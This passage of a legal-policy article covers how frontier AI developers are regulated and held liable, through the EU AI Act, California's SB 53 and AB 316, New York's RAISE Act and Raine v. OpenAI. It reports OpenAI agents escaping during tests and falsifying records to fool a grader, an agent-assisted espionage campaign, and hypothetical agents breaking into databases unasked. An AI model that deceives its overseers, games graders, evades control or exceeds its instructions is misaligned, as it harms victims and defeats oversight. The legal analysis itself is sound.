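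### Rules for developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan would therefore regulate the developer as a business. In their example, a law would apply to any company that spends more than $1 billion a year developing general-purpose AI. The company's duties could cover training, testing, security and internal use of models, as well as released products. They thought only five to ten American companies were working at the frontier.

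Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight, so American regulators supervise many banks as institutions. A drug maker's actions don't usually make a medicine riskier after it leaves the factory, so it makes more sense to approve each drug. AI is more like banking, because a developer has to keep monitoring a model for new attacks and faults. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Ball and Ramakrishnan think that safety is often not a property of the model. But they conclude that the law should focus on the largest developers, because those companies build and control most of the systems around the most powerful models.

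The Hugging Face attack supports this approach, because rules for customers or new releases would not have covered OpenAI's internal tests. A rule for the company could have required it to report the agents' first escapes in May or June. The duty to report would have been the same whether the agents or OpenAI were to blame, so the rule would also have avoided that argument.

A company might try to avoid the rules by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that the few developers at the frontier would find it hard to hide. A more serious objection is that dangerous capabilities could spread to companies that spend far less. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer, but they support heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, which Narayanan and Kapoor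 also recommend.

Once lawmakers decide whom to regulate, they must still decide what to require. Ball and Ramakrishnan list options from simple disclosure to constant government inspection like that of nuclear power plants, and they take no position because they may disagree with each other. Lawfare reports that the US executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organisation, a government-supervised body whose rules would bind all frontier developers. Critics fear that the industry would capture it or that its rules would be stifling.

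### What the EU and American state laws cover

Existing laws mix these approaches. The EU's AI Act sorts applications by use. It bans a few, such as social scoring, and puts strict duties on high-risk ones, such as systems that select job applicants or assess people's credit. It also sets duties for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", a category similar to the "frontier models" of American law, as *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

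The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet these duties. It names four risks they must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The first three could involve misuse, while loss of control is mainly about the system's own conduct.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) puts misuse and autonomous harm into one definition. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of three ways:

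- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The table compares what triggers each set of rules and which harms it covers.

| Rules | What triggers them | Misuse | The system's own conduct |
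|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, applications | The use, such as hiring or credit scoring | Banned practices; foreseeable misuse of high-risk systems | Accuracy, robustness and human oversight of high-risk systems |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice, general-purpose models | The model, presumed above 10^25 operations | Weapons, cyber offence, manipulation | Loss of control |
| California's SB 53 | The model, above 10^26 operations; more duties if the developer's revenue exceeds $500 million | Help with weapons; unsupervised attacks that a person ordered | Unsupervised attacks that nobody ordered; evasion of control |

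SB 53 covers developers based on their models, but many of its duties concern the company as a whole. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that addresses risks from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of those risks, normally every three months.

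But SB 53 doesn't set a standard that the framework has to meet, so a company with a weak framework can comply by following it. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) complains that no law yet requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. SB 53 also caps penalties at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large.

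ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* counts three states that have enacted laws on frontier safety frameworks. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that an earlier version of the New York bill counted a harm only if it was a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. Under that test, a developer could argue that a criminal's decision to misuse the model was not a probable result of releasing it. Later amendments brought the bill closer to SB 53. Illinois has taken up the same subject in SB 315.

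Not all of these rules apply yet. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in the National Law Review, reports that the EU has postponed its duties for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028. So in the EU, the rules for powerful models began to apply before most of the rules for uses.

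### Two attacks under California's definition

SB 53 does not depend on who wanted the harm. If a criminal orders an agent to rob a bank and then leaves it alone, the robbery falls under the same clause as one the agent began unasked. This avoids having to prove intent, but much then depends on how closely a human supervised the agent.

An espionage campaign like GTG-1002's might fall outside all three parts of the definition even if it caused $2 billion of damage. People approved the main steps of GTG-1002's campaign, so a lawyer could argue that it had meaningful human oversight. It involved none of the listed kinds of weapon, and Claude did what its users wanted. The same attack could fall within the definition if the spies supervised Claude less closely. Legislators may have wanted to leave supervised hacking to ordinary criminal law, but a developer would still need to guard against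 it.

Developers must report "critical safety incidents", but most kinds require a death, an injury or a catastrophe, and the Hugging Face attack caused none of these. The remaining kind involves a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it, and must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

OpenAI's agents falsified records to fool an automated grader that they had only imagined, in a test designed to measure hacking rather than deception. OpenAI's duty to report the attack would depend on whether an imagined grader counts as one of the developer's controls, and on how much evidence the episode provides about the risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could reasonably argue that it had no such duty, although the attack was one of the clearest warnings so far.

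SB 53 also excludes risks from lawful activity by the federal government, so a lawful federal system for predicting protests would not count as a catastrophic risk, however much harm it did.

### Raine v. OpenAI and the defence of misuse

These laws mainly govern what developers do before harm happens. Afterwards, people who were harmed may sue for compensation. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August.

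The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) makes seven claims. Two are for strict product liability, under which a company can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful. They allege that ChatGPT had a defective design and that OpenAI failed to warn people of its dangers. Two more make the same allegations as negligence, which requires carelessness. The other three are for unfair business practices, wrongful death, and harms Adam could have sued over if he had lived. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes this and similar cases as attempts to apply familiar legal doctrines to a new kind of harm.

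OpenAI replied in November 2025. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes its argument that Adam's injuries were due, in whole or in part, to his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause*, the company also cited his violations of its rules. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. Its lawyers said Adam had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times.

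"Misuse" has its wide sense here. Adam was the victim, and nobody suggests he was the kind of malicious user that developers try to ban. A company can still use the word in court to shift some or all of the responsibility to a suicidal teenager, even if it would never call him a bad actor.

The plaintiffs blame the product's design. Lawyers for several other families summarised eight cases, including the Raines', in a petition asking for one judge to handle them all. They said the plaintiffs in all eight accused OpenAI of releasing an unreasonably dangerous product without adequate testing. The alleged faults included a memory that stored intimate details, human-like mannerisms, and sycophancy, meaning a tendency to mirror and affirm whatever the user feels.

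No court has decided who is right. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) combined Raine with 11 other cases on 3 February and paused them until a trial judge could take over. OpenAI had supported the petition, which Matthew Raine opposed. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* notes that the court had not resolved whether OpenAI owed a duty, whether ChatGPT was defective or whether it caused the death. In November 2026, Hindustan Times still listed the case among the growing number of lawsuits against OpenAI.

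National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) describes other questions the court may have to settle. Strict liability applies to products but not services, and OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service". AI companies may also claim protection under the First Amendment or Section 230, a federal law that shields websites from liability for what other people post.

An earlier case against the chatbot company Character Technologies gives only limited guidance. The National Law Review reports that the judge treated the chatbot as a product, at least for claims about its design. According to Mondaq, the same decision left that question open. The parties settled before the court decided whether the company was liable.

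State governments have joined families in suing OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight state attorneys general sued the company separately on 14 October. Oregon sued in November, seeking stronger safeguards and at least $2 billion, according to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026).

### When is misuse foreseeable?

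Product law requires companies to allow for what courts call foreseeable misuse in their designs and warnings. A chair maker, for example, knows that people will stand on chairs to change light bulbs. If a chair collapses under someone doing this, the maker can't avoid liability just by pointing out that the person should have been sitting. Someone who used the chair as a raft would have a much weaker claim, because that misuse is much harder to foresee.

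Under California's standard jury instructions, a company that raises misuse as a defence must prove that the misuse was so extraordinary that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it, and that it should therefore count as the only cause of the harm. If the misuse was foreseeable, the jury can still reduce the damages to account for the user's share of the fault. For example, if the jury set damages at $10 million and found the user 30% to blame, the company would owe $7 million.

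So the most important word in OpenAI's reply is "unforeseeable". It was not hard to foresee that some teenagers would use ChatGPT against the rules, or that some users would be suicidal. The 100 referrals to crisis services are evidence for both sides, because they suggest that OpenAI had taken precautions but also that it expected people to talk to ChatGPT about suicide. The Raines would still have to prove that a defect caused Adam's death, which OpenAI denies.

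Foreseeability is harder to judge when a user deliberately hurts someone else. The widow of a man killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University claims that ChatGPT enabled the attack. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's response that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. Any company with hundreds of millions of customers can foresee that a few will plan violence, but this doesn't mean it can tell which ones. That general knowledge may be enough reason to design a safer product, but a duty to warn the police about a particular person would require more specific knowledge.

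The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to assess the risks from foreseeable misuse. It defines this as use that the provider did not intend but that "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from the system's interaction with other AI systems.

American courts have begun to look at particular software features instead of asking whether software in general is a product. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), they consider warnings, default settings, safeguards, foreseeable misuse and whether a safer design was possible. In a lawsuit over citations invented by a chatbot, for example, a court could consider the chatbot's design as well as the lawyer's failure to check the citations.

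### AB 316 and the defence of autonomy

A company could also blame the AI system. After Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, the airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity", and lost. The law firm Baker Botts presents California's AB 316 as a response to such arguments.

The governor signed AB 316 in October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Under the law as AGORA reproduces it, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm cannot argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". In a letter asking the governor to sign the bill, supporters at the University of San Diego said that companies should not escape responsibility by blaming machines they had designed to operate autonomously, and that even the bill's opponents agreed this should be the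 law.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) lists cases where the issue might arise, including self-driving cars, medical diagnosis and home security systems that meet unusual conditions. If a home security system locked out an ambulance crew, neither its maker nor the landlord who installed it could argue in defence that the system had made its own decision.

But AB 316 does not make anyone liable. The plaintiff still has to prove the case, and the law expressly preserves other defences, including evidence that the defendant didn't cause the harm, that the harm was unforeseeable, or that someone else was at fault. A company that cannot argue that the agent acted on its own can still argue that nobody could have expected the agent's actions, which may persuade a jury for much the same reason.

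Under California's AB 316, a company whose agent deletes a customer's files can no longer argue that the agent acted by itself. It can still argue that the customer carelessly gave the agent too much access, as evidence of comparative fault, meaning each party's share of the blame. A company with a faulty agent therefore has a reason to describe the incident as misuse.

A proposal by Ball would strengthen that incentive. *Liability for Misuse of Models* describes his plan for government-licensed private standards bodies, which developers could choose to join in return for protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. The plan could encourage good safety practices, and the protection is reasonable where a company has done everything it could to stop a criminal. But the protection would apply only if a court called the harm misuse, so millions of dollars could depend on whether a harm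 was classed as careless use or autonomous harm.

Publicity about autonomous AI also affects liability. OpenAI published a report on the Hugging Face attack, so it would find it hard to claim that a similar attack was unforeseeable. That is fair to future victims, but it could make companies less willing to investigate incidents and publish what they find. Similarly, a law that applied only to models with known dangerous tendencies would discourage companies from looking for those tendencies.

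### When nobody gave the order

Criminal law is especially hard to apply to an attack that no person ordered. The main American law on hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without permission. A company's guilt usually depends on what its employees did and intended, and an AI agent is not an employee. Prosecutors might have a case if managers knew that an agent was attacking someone and let it continue. Their case would be much weaker if the staff were only careless.

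A civil lawsuit doesn't usually require intent, but the victim would have to work out whom to sue. If the clinic manager asked only for a comparison of storage prices, the data company could sue her, the firm that sold her the agent, and the developer of the underlying model. AB 316 would stop all three from arguing that the agent acted autonomously. The manager could still argue that she asked for nothing wrong. The seller could blame the model, and the developer could say that the seller gave the agent too many permissions. Any of them could argue that the data company should have protected its database better.

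The records needed to settle this would mostly belong to the seller and the developer. The data company might see that someone had copied 10,000 files, but not what the manager had typed or why the agent treated a break-in as part of its task. It might have to sue just to get that evidence.

Liability also depends on the kind of loss. Strict product liability normally covers injuries to people and damage to their property. Copying a company's records may be neither, since the company still has the originals. Courts are also often reluctant to award negligence damages to a stranger who has lost only money. Liability is therefore easier to establish when a self-driving car hits a pedestrian than when an agent breaks into a database, even if nobody ordered either act.

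The EU has answered some of these questions in its new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and counts destroyed or corrupted data as damage. But only individuals can claim under it, and it excludes data used for professional purposes. It would help a person whose agent wiped her family photographs but not the company that stored the clinics' records.

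Foreseeability may be the most difficult question. Product liability law developed around machines whose faults engineers could usually trace and repeat. Developers can foresee that some AI agents will exceed their instructions, but often not which target an agent will attack or how it will get in. Developers will be liable for most such attacks if a plaintiff only has to show that the developer could expect harm of that general type, but for very few if the developer must have been able to predict the particular attack. Under the second test, a less predictable agent would also expose its developer to less liability.
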